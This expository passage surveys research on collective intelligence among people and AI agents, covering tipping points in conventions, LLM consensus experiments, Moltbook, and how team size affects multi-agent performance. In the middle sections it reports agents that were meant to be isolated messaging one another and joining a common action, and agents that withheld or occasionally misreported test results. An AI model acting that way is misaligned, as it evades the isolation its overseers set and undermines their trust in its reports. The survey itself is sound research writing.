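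A simple case shows why. A set of n ideas can form 2^n − 1 combinations, counting single ideas. Suppose each combination has the same small chance per year of producing a new idea. Each new idea roughly doubles the number of combinations, and so roughly halves the wait for the next one. If the first wait is 100 years, the next is 50, then 25, and infinitely many ideas arrive within 200 years. Infinitely many still arrive in a finite time if only pairs can combine, because the number of pairs grows roughly as n², which makes p equal to 2. Losing old ideas can stop the process while n is small, but once n is large, new ideas arrive faster than old ones are lost.

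The explosion comes from assuming that every possible combination of ideas gets tried each year, however many there are, as if somebody were always free to try it. With 60 ideas, a billion people each testing one combination a second would need about 37 years to try them all, and with 70 ideas about 37,000 years. Reed's law for the value of networks likewise counts every possible group.

Suppose instead that a fixed number of people can each test a fixed number of combinations a year, and that a constant share of the tests succeed. New ideas then arrive at a constant rate, so p is 0 and there is no singularity. Choosing better combinations to test would raise that rate a great deal, but only until people were choosing as well as anyone can. Runaway growth would return only if new ideas increased the number of tests. They did this for thousands of years by helping to feed more people, and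 AI researchers might increase the number of tests again.

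## Tipping points in shared behaviour, among people and AI agents

A group can also change abruptly without discovering anything. The office described earlier reached its tipping point when enough committed members refused to use anything but the new chat program, and everyone else switched too.

Such a switch brings a group into agreement but doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. The new program may be no better than email, and a group can just as easily tip towards a mistake. Tipping points matter for collective intelligence mainly because it may require shared conventions. Lu and colleagues argue that agents that can't spread even a simple convention are unlikely to be able to reason together (*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*).

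### A committed quarter

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, people met in random pairs, looked at a photograph of a face and gave it a name. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. They saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

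The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. Where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6% of the other people were using the new name at the end. Where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. With only five groups in each range, the experiment is better evidence that a tipping point exists than of exactly where it lies.

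A short calculation shows where the jump comes from. Suppose people remember the last 12 names they heard and use whichever was more common, choosing at random if there is a tie. Let C be the committed share of the group, q the share of all names spoken that are new, and f(q) the chance that the new name wins in one person's memory. Then

q = C + (1 − C)·f(q)

With C at 20%, about 2% of the other people are using the new name at any moment, because they happen to have met unusually many confederates. They soon return to the old name. As C rises, these temporary converts become common enough to convert others. Above about 24.2%, the equation's only remaining solution is that everyone uses the new name. The simulations by Centola and colleagues give almost the same figure, 24.3%, for large populations.

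The tipping point depends heavily on memory. If people went by only the last three names, the same calculation would put it at 11%. The researchers found much the same tipping point in simulated populations of 20 and 100,000. Connecting more people therefore doesn't bring a group closer to tipping unless it raises the committed share.

Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere. Their players had no attachment to either name, and the payments strongly rewarded agreement. Earlier estimates ranged from 10%, in a theoretical model of language, to nearly 40%, in research on women in leadership.

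### When one supporter isn't enough

A cold can spread through a single contact, but people often need more than that before they change a habit. Two friends at the same table may persuade somebody whom neither could have persuaded alone. Iacopo Iacopini and colleagues built this kind of reinforcement into a model of spreading behaviour in 2019, and Lu and colleagues adapted it for AI agents. In its simplest form,

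dx/dt = −x + (1 − x)(a·x + b·x²)

Here x is the share of people who have adopted the behaviour. The first term is the rate at which they give it up. Everyone else adopts it at a rate of a·x by meeting one adopter and b·x² by meeting two together. The second rate uses x² because that is the chance that two random companions have both adopted the behaviour.

If b is zero, the behaviour dies out when a is below 1. Above that, the share of people who keep it up rises smoothly with a, following 1 − 1/a, and is 9% when a is 1.1 and 33% when a is 1.5. If a is only 0.5, single contacts can't keep the behaviour going, and it dies out from any starting point until b reaches about 2.9. The share it can hold then jumps from zero to 41%. When b is 4 it can hold about 70%, but only if more than 18% adopt it at the start. With fewer, pairs of adopters are too rare to replace the people who give up. The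 ants' scent trails worked in a similar way, since a busy trail could last where a quiet one faded.

Lu and colleagues simulated this with 100 agents that followed fixed rules. When agents met in threes and needed reinforcement from the group, a norm that 5% of agents supported at the start ended with 1.6% adoption, and one that 15% supported ended with 96.6%. At 10%, some runs ended near 1% and others near 96%, with nothing in between. In groups of five, the critical share of initial supporters was nearly 15%.

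The researchers wrote the need for reinforcement into the rules, so the jump shows what such a rule does, but not whether real AI agents follow one. In the same simulations, requiring group reinforcement made the change sharper but harder to start. When an agent could instead adopt the norm from a single partner, initial support of 5% was enough to bring adoption to 91%.

### Conventions among language models

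Andrea Baronchelli, who had worked on the 2018 experiment, later helped run the naming game with language models in place of people. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used populations of 24 agents, with every agent in a population running on the same model. In each randomly chosen pair, both agents picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed an agent's last five meetings and contained no information about a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on a letter within 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 took about as long.

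Which letter won depended partly on a bias that emerged as the agents interacted. Choosing between Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time at their first meeting, which is indistinguishable from chance, so testing them one at a time on their first choice would have missed the bias. By their third meeting, they picked M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to failure. After failing to match twice, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%.

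The bias also shifted the tipping point. Once a population had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents committed to the other one, and found that it took more of them to overturn the favoured letter than the unfavoured one. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, which is one agent among 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the letter they didn't favour without any committed agents. The 2% isn't strictly comparable, because those agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and short memories lower the tipping point. But a range this wide makes it unlikely that AI agents have a single figure like the 25% in Centola's groups.

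### Whether larger groups agree more easily

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers, joined by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then examined how the number of agents affects the outcome. They wanted to study populations too large to run directly on language models, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each of two words in all 1,365 possible memory states, and simulated populations using those probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with real models.

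The researchers chose words with social meaning, which tend to bring out a model's biases. In one test, agents running on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African". They had no clear preference at first, but populations came to favour "African".

| Agents | Share of agreements that were on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small population, whichever word gets a lucky early lead tends to win. As the population grows, the luck averages out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to experience decides the result. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. This size is a threshold only in a loose sense, because certainty increases gradually with population size, and the size at which the last exceptions disappear depends partly on how many runs the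 researchers do.

Some groups reversed their members' preference. Agents running on Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" when they chose alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that the group departs from its members' individual preferences, though in AI safety "misalignment" usually means a departure from human values.

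Size had the opposite effect in an experiment in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The agents started evenly split between two arbitrary options, and each read a list of all the others' current choices before choosing again. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did in the time allowed.

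For nearly every model, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose the first option:

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Agents choose at random when β is 0 and always join the majority when it is very large. The same formula describes how atoms line up in a simple model of a magnet.

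If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Full agreement requires more. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents contains about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. That number is below one when

β > ½ ln N

A group of 50 therefore needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. For most models β fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which full agreement became practically impossible. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and these models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models can probably agree in much larger groups.

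*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the work, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can socialise effectively without rigid rules. The comparison is too favourable to the models, because keeping up relationships is much harder than copying the majority from a list. A thousand people might also be able to copy the majority if they could all see the running total.

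The two results on size are compatible because the agents had different information. In De Marzo's experiment, a bigger group meant a longer list to read and more agents who might stray from the majority. In Flint's, an agent dealt with one partner at a time, whatever the group's size. Neither task had a right answer, so we can't use either to judge whether larger groups decide better. AlphaGalileo mentions a follow-up study in which agents that behaved well individually unanimously made wrong decisions as a group.

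### Agreement without influence

Agents can also agree without affecting one another, as people do when they all open umbrellas in the rain. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) tried to separate shared bias from influence. Identical agents were placed on a square grid, up to 35 by 35, and each held the answer "yes" or "no". One at a time, they looked at their four neighbours' answers and chose their own. With two of the three models tested, lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, took the grid from disorder to near-complete agreement, much as the magnetic fields of iron atoms line up when the iron cools.

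De Nobili then fitted each agent's choices with the formula

log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + J·s)

where s is the number of neighbours answering "yes" minus the number answering "no". J measures the neighbours' influence and h measures the model's own leaning. In all three models, h was much larger than J. For the small Llama model at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. With those values, an agent gives its favoured answer 99.6% of the time when its neighbours are evenly split, and still gives it 94% of the time when all four disagree. This was the model whose agents responded most to their neighbours.

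A magnet has a sharp critical point only when nothing outside it favours one direction. With a strong bias towards one direction, the change is a smooth crossover. Agents running on another model, Phi-4-mini, hardly responded to their neighbours, yet their fluctuations grew with the size of the grid as they do in the textbook magnet. Someone who looked only at that curve could easily have reported a phase transition.

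The choice of words explains part of this result. De Marzo and colleagues had found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", so they used meaningless letters instead. De Nobili swapped the two words in half the runs, which balances the averages but does not remove each agent's preference. De Nobili's models were also small. Rewording the prompt, De Nobili reports, can greatly change the balance between bias and influence.

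Agents that exchange reasons do influence one another, which can correct mistakes or amplify biases. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents, that traded short messages for eight rounds. On mathematics questions with two possible answers, wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to the wrong one, and agents with the correct answer had the most influence. On political statements, opinions often drifted towards the political right.

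As a control for any claim about a tipping point among AI agents, researchers could ask the same agents the same question with no contact between them. If 95% give the same answer anyway, near-unanimity in a connected group is no evidence that the group tipped.

### Moltbook

The largest natural case is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes agents posting, commenting, voting and gathering in sub-forums, much as people do on Reddit. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. If connecting enough agents were sufficient for collective behaviour, Moltbook would be an obvious place to find it.

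Lu and colleagues examined Moltbook's public records from January to March. Only 174,458 of its 1.6 million registered agents appeared in them, and 93.5% of posts received no replies. There were still more comments (3.16 million) than posts (2.36 million), so most comments must have gone to a small share of posts. A few hubs dominated participation. On a scale from 0 (all agents take part in equally many discussions) to 1 (a single agent accounts for all participation), Moltbook scored 0.863, compared with 0.371 for face-to-face contacts at a scientific conference. Votes were even more lopsided, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts drew 96.64% of upvotes.

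Many of these accounts may not have been independent. Lu and colleagues looked for four signs of coordination, such as near-identical posts and bursts of posts less than a second apart. They found at least one sign in 66.1% of active accounts and at least two in 37.0%. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts suggested that 94% had been flagged correctly. However, posting several times within seconds is ordinary for a program, though it would be suspicious in a person, so 37.0% may be the safer figure. Either way, 1.6 million is a poor guide to how many separate agents were interacting.

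These figures describe what happened on Moltbook, but the claim that it sits below a threshold comes from a fitted model. Lu and colleagues put measurements of the platform's structure into their version of the group-reinforcement equation and estimated that a norm would need more than 30% initial supporters to take over. They didn't introduce a norm on Moltbook to see whether it spread. They compare the 30% with the platform's 6.5% reply rate, but a share of supporters and a share of answered posts are different quantities. They also varied the model's uncertain parameters, and only 31% of the combinations allowed behaviour to jump suddenly at the conference but not on Moltbook.

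Lu and colleagues blame the pattern of links and not the agents, but their own test with 22 language models makes this hard to accept in full. Small groups discussed whether to state their confidence as a percentage and number their points. Under identical conditions, final adoption ranged from almost none of the agents with one model to almost all of them with another. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a second platform to separate the effects of Moltbook's design from those of its agents.

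Other researchers did find collective behaviour on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on their communities' norms and enforced them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that interaction on the site is largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour, without sustained exchange. Both can be true, because agents can adopt a forum's style without having conversations.

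### What a shared goal changes

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them had joined a common action. Moltbook has more than a hundred times as many active accounts, so the size of the group can't explain why these agents acted together.

The agents' goals might explain the difference. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had given its agents the same difficult test. What one agent learned was likely to help another, so they had a reason to read and answer messages. Moltbook's agents had no common task, and most had little to gain from a reply.

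The comparison is only suggestive. The two sets of agents differed in many other ways, and METR investigated this set because its members had acted together. We don't know how many other groups with a shared goal did not act together. A shared goal wasn't enough even here, since Axios reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, and most of them never joined the exchange.

These numbers also do not show that there was a tipping point. If each agent joined because joining helped with its own test, 700 could have joined one after another without a critical share having to join first. In the equation for spreading behaviour, a shared goal would raise a, the rate at which a single contact is enough to pass the behaviour on. Once a is above 1, the behaviour can spread from a handful of agents. A shared goal may therefore remove the need for a critical mass, in which case watching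 for a committed quarter of the group would give no warning.

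## Whether teams of AI agents solve problems better past a critical point

Agents that share a goal have a reason to tell one another what they learn. Long before language models, researchers asked whether this sharing could suddenly improve a group's ability to solve problems.

In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987), Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, physicists at Xerox, predicted that large AI programs would change suddenly from disjointed parts into coherent structures once the links between the parts passed a critical number. One of their examples was a network of concepts in which each active concept activates its neighbours. With few links, the activity stays near where it started. Above the critical number, it can spread through much of the network. Here too, the connectivity threshold describes only how far an effect can travel.

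In *Cooperative Solution of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (1991), Clearwater, Huberman and Hogg tested programs that exchanged hints while solving number puzzles. They noted that people widely believed cooperating agents solve problems faster, but knew little about how much faster. In a classic puzzle of this kind, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each of ten letters stands for a different digit, which allows about 3.6 million combinations. Learning that D is 5 leaves 362,880, and learning that T is 0 leaves 40,320. Two correct hints make the search 90 times smaller, so searchers that exchange hints can gain more than in proportion to their number. Later programs that told one another about dead ends sometimes achieved such gains in groups of up to about ten.

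Such gains depend heavily on which single searcher the group is compared with. One computer can always simulate ten searchers by running them in turn, with the same total work. If ten cooperating searchers finish more than ten times as fast as one, the single searcher must have been using a poor method, because it could have finished sooner by simulating the group. When researchers ran cooperating searchers on a single processor, the searchers often did worse than good standard methods.

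### When wrong answers die out

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, derived a critical point for this kind of cooperation. Suppose a team of agents wants to know which combination of settings makes a program crash. Each candidate answer starts as a single setting. Every round, each surviving candidate branches into b longer ones by adding another setting. Each agent tests m candidates per round and sends the results to d other agents, where d is its communication degree. Agents that receive a result delete any candidates it rules out. If q is the chance that one result rules out a given wrong candidate, the number of wrong candidates is multiplied every round by about

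b(1 − mq)^d

Branching multiplies the wrong candidates by b, and the results from each contact leave a share of 1 − mq of them standing. (Agents also delete candidates that fail their own tests, but this matters little while there are many wrong ones.)

With b = 2, m = 1 and q = 0.1, an agent with six contacts has a factor of 2 × 0.9^6, or 1.06. With seven contacts, the factor is 0.96. Over 20 rounds, 1,000 wrong candidates grow to about 3,400 with six contacts and shrink to about 410 with seven. The critical degree, at which the factor is exactly 1, is about 6.6.

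The factor works like the reproduction number k in a chain of ideas, except that mistakes are spreading, so a value below 1 is better. It doesn't include the number of agents, so teams of 40 and 4,000 have the same critical degree. Adding agents brings a team closer to the threshold only if each agent also gets more contacts.

Suppose the search starts with the right candidate and 99 wrong ones, and after 20 rounds somebody picks at random from those that remain.

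| Contacts per agent | Wrong candidates left, on average | Chance of picking the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 41 | 2% |
| 8 | 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 12 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The chance of success rises steeply but smoothly, and most of the rise comes a little after the critical degree. In simulations with 80 simple programs, Zheng and colleagues found that the rise became steeper as the searches became longer.

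A team that crosses this threshold solves the problem. By 12 contacts there is practically nothing left to gain, and solving a problem does not by itself produce more agents or better ones, so crossing the threshold does not lead to endless growth. Zheng and colleagues call the solved state "absorbing", a physicist's term for a state that a system can't leave.

### Four kinds of search

Whether there is a threshold at all depends on the problem.

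| Kind of search | Example | What a wrong guess rules out | Critical number of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Guessing a password | Only itself | None |
| Chain | Following clues that each lead to the next | Only itself | None |
| Hierarchical | Tracing a fault to a machine, then to a part of it | Everything further down that branch | Rises with depth |
| Factorizable | Finding the settings that cause a crash | Every candidate that includes the wrong setting | Falls with depth |

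In needle and chain searches, wrong candidates don't multiply, so communication has no growth to reverse. A hundred agents can guess a hundred passwords at once, and communication only keeps them from repeating one another's guesses. A chain of 20 clues takes 20 rounds however many agents work on it, and a single agent can finish it in that time.

In a hierarchical search, agents spread out over more and more branches, and most of what each one learns is useless to the others. If each level has ten options and m is 1, the theory gives a critical degree of about 59 contacts per agent for a search four levels deep and 119 for one seven levels deep. An agent in a team of 100 can have at most 99 contacts, so the team could pass the threshold on the first problem but not on the second.

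Depth helps in a factorizable search because a longer candidate contains more parts that a test might refute. With 46 possible parts and b = 2, Zheng and colleagues' simplified formula gives a critical degree of about 16 when the answer has four parts and 8 when it has eight. Cooperation helps most in this kind of search, for the same reason that hints helped with the number puzzles.

Real research probably mixes all four kinds. A team of chemists might quickly narrow down the ingredients of a new material by sharing failures, then wait months for a durability test that they can't split among themselves.

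### Forty agents

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory with teams of 40 agents on three factorizable problems. The agents had to solve an artificial puzzle, find which settings of an aircraft collision-avoidance program cause a failure, and work out which four of 16 possible terms belong in the equation for a moving object.

Simple programs that followed fixed rules and always shared their results matched the theory well. Agreement between measured and predicted critical degrees ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The largest discrepancy was on the physics problem, where the programs needed on average 17% more contacts than predicted.

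The researchers then used four language models: two small Qwen3.5 models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4 nano. In some runs the system passed on every result automatically, while in others the agents chose what to tell their contacts.

| Problem | Critical degree in theory | Measured, automatic sharing | Measured, agents choose what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 6.1 | 6.4–6.9 | 7.1–16.0 |
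| Aircraft software | 10.9 | 10.1–12.9 | 12.9–29.2 |
| Physics | 6.1 | 8.2–11.0 | 8.5–17.1 |

The theoretical values come from the paper, while the simplified formula gives 5.5 and 10.6. Two of the results for aircraft software are below the theoretical value, but within the margin of error. Otherwise, the models needed more contacts than the theory predicts, even when sharing was automatic. They tended to add parts that an agent had already confirmed, which left earlier mistakes untested, and they often repeated one another's experiments.

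When agents could choose what to share, they withheld many results. The prompt also allowed them to misreport results, but they did so in at most about 1% of reports. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B shared only 36% of their negative results, which rule out wrong candidates, while those running on GPT-6 Luna shared 84%. Agents running on Qwen3.5-4B shared about half of theirs, and their critical degree on the puzzle roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 12.8, as if each contact counted for half. Telling agents to maximise their own performance instead of the team's made little consistent difference.

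The critical degrees are less precise than their decimals suggest. The researchers tested agents with 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 contacts and estimated the critical degrees by drawing straight lines between those points. A value of 6.4 is thus an estimate based on teams whose agents had no contacts and teams whose agents had eight. The researchers also used only six versions of each problem. The effect of withholding results is large enough to be reliable despite these limits, but small differences between models may not be.

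### Cleverer agents that think alike

When Zheng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Luna, the critical degree usually stayed about the same or went up. With more time to think, agents converged on the same promising experiments, and an agent gains little from a contact that has just run the same test. The average number of different parts the agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on the aircraft software and from 14.2 to 8.8 on the physics problem.

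But when individual agents reasoned more, they were at least as likely to finish the task, and often more likely. A team can therefore move further from its threshold and still solve more problems. The critical degree measures whether wrong candidates spread, and good agents may find the right answer while many wrong candidates remain. Collective intelligence is about what a group achieves, so the number of problems solved matters more than the position of the threshold.

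Variety can be easy to restore. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, generally led agents to test a wider range of candidates. Lowering the temperature for GPT-5.4 nano noticeably raised the critical degree on the physics problem, though it changed little in most other cases. A designer could also give agents different starting points, which would preserve the benefits of careful reasoning.

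### When a team beats one agent

Most studies of AI teams vary the number of agents or how they are organised, and measure how many tasks they complete. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In the first kind, members never communicated, and in the second, they all communicated with one another. In the other two, a coordinator directed the members, who could also communicate directly in one kind but not the other.

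| Tasks | Success, single agent | Success, best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news while another reads company filings. To craft an object in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent, and then spent its effort on messages. Teams whose members never communicated did worst at planning, with a 17% success rate. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, using a team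 instead of a single agent changed performance by −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues report a threshold in how well a single agent performs. Once one agent succeeds on about 45% of a set of tasks, adding others tends to make the results worse, because the burden of coordination outweighs the remaining room for improvement. Using this rule, the researchers chose correctly between one agent and a team in 94% of the cases on the two task sets they used to check it.

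The 45% figure still needs caution. Teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents succeeded well over 45% of the time, and hardly better on computer administration, where single agents succeeded well under 45% of the time. The figure comes from a statistical term for how the benefit of extra agents changes with single-agent success. When the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks, that term was no longer statistically significant. Only the less interesting result remained, that systems do better on tasks a single agent already does well. The rule may be right, but it describes a tendency rather than an abrupt change.

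*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on tasks such as customer service, in which agents follow a written policy. In the two cases where a single agent was weak enough, by the rule, for a team to help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. But this is stronger evidence against that team's design than against the rule, because the team's planner couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that another agent used, and only 25% of its orders to change records went through as issued.

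### Splitting a budget and adding to it

Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total amount of text to work with as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). They found that the number of turns a team takes rises faster than its size:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns. The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Ten agents sharing 4,800 tokens would have about 31 for each turn, which is barely a sentence. The researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four.

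This answers a practical question about how to use a fixed amount of computing, but people who predict a leap from connecting more minds usually assume that each new mind adds its own capacity to think. A team that could use ten times as much computing as one agent would be much less constrained, though its agents would still have to use some of that computing to read one another's messages. Kim's teams also used tokens less efficiently than single agents. Teams with a coordinator had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents had a fifth.

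When the researchers varied team size from one to nine, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. Agents running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in smaller teams when every agent talked to every other. These curves look more like Gunther's law, in which performance peaks and then declines, than like a threshold beyond which teams do better.

### Up to a thousand agents

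Larger teams give mixed results too. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) notes in a short survey that extra calls to a model don't always improve the answer, and that debate among agents doesn't always beat a single well-tuned model.

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested the largest teams, linking more than a thousand agents in various networks. Irregular networks did better than regular ones. As the number of agents grew, performance followed an S-shaped curve. The steep part, which they call "collaborative emergence", looks more like a threshold in size than any of the other results. Performance then levels off, and they acknowledge limits to how far adding agents helps.

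But an S-shaped curve can appear even when agents don't cooperate. If each agent works alone and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten agents, 10% with a hundred, 63% with a thousand and nearly 100% with ten thousand. These chances form an S on a graph that gives equal space to each tenfold increase in the number of agents.

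*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) tests these explanations by comparing the best result from many independent agents with the best from one or more teams of ten, on 12 tasks. With ten agents in total, the team scored 10% higher on average than the best independent agent. With a hundred, the best of ten teams scored 27% higher. The gap was widest on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. When the task was to put a proof of Carleson's theorem, a hard result in mathematics, into a form a computer can check, the best of a hundred independent agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Communication therefore helped here, beyond giving the group more attempts.

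On the four tasks where the researchers tried a single large team, its score rose unsteadily with size and then fell between 64 and 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of a hundred by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of a hundred did worse than the best of a hundred agents that never communicated. Separate teams can pursue different approaches for longer, as the partly connected groups of students did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. But using separate teams requires a person or an automatic test to recognise the best result at the end.

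Other large teams have kept improving as they grew. Anthropic scaled teams from one agent to a hundred on 24-hour tasks, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that scores rose with diminishing returns. The best size seems to depend on the task and on how the team divides its work. In *AutoScientists* (2026), whose agents organise themselves to run scientific experiments, the largest crew was never the best, and on one task the two smallest crews beat the standard crew of nine. Running more agents at once did finish the work faster at similar quality, a gain that final scores don't show.

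| Study | Agents in one team | How results change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1–9 | Rise to a peak, at seven agents for one model |
| *AutoScientists* | Small crews, usually nine | Vary by task, and the largest crew is never best |
| Anthropic's tests, reported in *Avalon-M1* | 1–100 | Rise with diminishing returns |
| *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* | Up to 100 | Rise unsteadily, then fall after 64 |
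| Qian and colleagues | Up to more than 1,000 | Follow an S-shaped curve and level off |

None of these curves keeps getting steeper. They come from different models, tasks and budgets, so the peak in one and the steady rise in another don't contradict each other.

Researchers might use a small trial to predict how the benefit of adding agents changes as a team grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after people's tendency to contribute less individually as their group grows, estimates how many members of a team supply independent evidence. If the parameter β in its formula is close to 0, the number of useful members has a hard ceiling, but if β is above 0, extra agents still add something. The ceiling resembles the earlier result for correlated errors, in which a crowd of any size was equivalent to only a limited number of independent judges. The method should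 work as long as nothing new happens at larger sizes, but a small trial would miss a threshold that only larger teams reach.

### Nine hundred and fifty agents and an enzyme

Some of the most impressive results come from groups far larger than those in most of these experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA databases, with only high-level direction from its scientists. Like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, the new system sits next to repeated stretches of DNA. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that there were around 950 agents and that nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

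How much the agents did by themselves is in dispute. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

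Even if the agents needed no help, one search at one size can't show a threshold. Perhaps 50 agents would have found the enzymes in a few more days, or one agent eventually. A database search is easy to divide. If each agent mainly read its own portion, this was close to a needle search, in which more agents cover more ground and there is no critical number of contacts. If each agent had one chance in a thousand of noticing the pattern, there would have been a 61% chance that at least one of 950 agents working independently would notice it.

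*Avalon-M1* reports that about ten thousand OpenAI agents were working at once in the group that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents could message one another, but nobody tried the problem with a single agent. Researchers also chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. The result shows that a large group of people and agents can solve a very hard problem, but not how much the group's size contributed.

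### A comparison that could show a threshold

Researchers could test this by giving the same hard problems to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 identical agents, as suggested earlier for a global brain. At each size, they would compare a connected team with the same number of agents working without contact, and with a single agent given as much computing as the whole team. The agents without contact would show how much improvement comes from extra attempts, and the single agent would show how much comes from extra thinking. Only the connected team's gain beyond both can come from connection.

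An experiment should vary the number of contacts separately from the number of agents, since contacts are what matter in Zheng's theory. If there is a threshold, the gap between connected and unconnected agents would widen suddenly at about the same number of contacts in each run. That number should also move in the predicted direction when agents report fewer results or the problem becomes deeper. If the gap widens steadily instead, connection helps but there is no critical point.

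Scoring can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If a team improves from 80% to 95% to 99% on each step, its success on the whole task goes from 1% to 36% to 82%. Researchers should record partial progress too, and test closely spaced team sizes wherever the curve is steep.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to this design, because they held the team at 40 agents and included some with no contacts. Repeating the full comparison 20 times would require running about 67,000 agents for each problem, roughly 70 times as many as the enzyme search used. This may be one reason companies tend to report a single large run.

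## Whether networked AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion

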